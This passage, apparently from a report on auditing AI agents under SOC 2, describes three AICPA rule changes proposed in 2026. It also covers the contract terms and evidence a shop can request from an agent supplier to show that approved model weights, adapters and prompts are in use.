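The AICPA also proposed three changes to its own rules during 2026, and each could affect how accountants examine an agent.

The earliest change is a proposed update to the general standards for accountants' examinations, which apply to SOC 2 among many other engagements. The AICPA (2026) announced in February that its Auditing Standards Board would ask for comments on the update, partly because accountants now report on subjects such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. The board published drafts in February and March and accepted comments until June 30. The final rules may differ, but Bright Defense expects the change to draw more attention to whether evidence is complete and reliable. If it does, accountants should become less willing to accept an undated screenshot or a spreadsheet that a supplier typed up.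 The change would add nothing about AI to the SOC 2 criteria.

The second is the revision of the trust services criteria that KPMG had called forthcoming. The AICPA published a draft in October, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives January 15, 2027 as the deadline for comments. The revision would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. KPMG expected the new criteria to be written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, a shorter report for the general public.

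Umesh lists the AI subjects among the new points of focus: governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, labels on AI-generated output, training data and automated decisions. Two of them are close to the subject of CC6.8 but don't cover it. "Prompt manipulation" probably refers to users who trick a model with their messages, not to an employee who edits the system prompt. Data poisoning happens before a model is finished, so controls against it wouldn't detect a file swapped afterwards. The draft's separate point of focus on third-party components covers AI models, and a supplier could reasonably respond to it by checking digests, though a point of focus wouldn't require the supplier to do so.

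In November the AICPA proposed a third change, to the criteria for how a company describes its system, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported. These criteria get less attention than the others but could matter a lot here. An accountant will naturally ask which control protects the base model, the adapter and the system prompt if Tillbrook's description names each of them, but will have no reason to ask if it mentions only "AI-powered support".

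None of these changes is in force as of early December 2026. Most customers won't see a report based on the new trust services criteria until 2028, although suppliers could adopt them early once the AICPA approves them.

### What a customer can ask for in the meantime

An online shop that wants to buy Tillbrook's agent can, without waiting for the AICPA, ask Tillbrook to promise in the contract to serve it only with approved versions of the code, weights and prompt. That promise would make it hard for Tillbrook to leave the weights out of its controls on the ground that they aren't software.

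The shop can also search the report for the controls under CC6.8 and CC8.1 and read what the accountant tested. Zeltser advises buyers of certified agents to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because a vague phrase such as "the agent" usually means the audit didn't cover what the buyer will use. The same advice applies to SOC 2 reports. If the tests mention only laptops and code changes, the shop should ask Tillbrook for one verification log from the past month, with its manifest and approval. A supplier that runs the check can find these in a few minutes.
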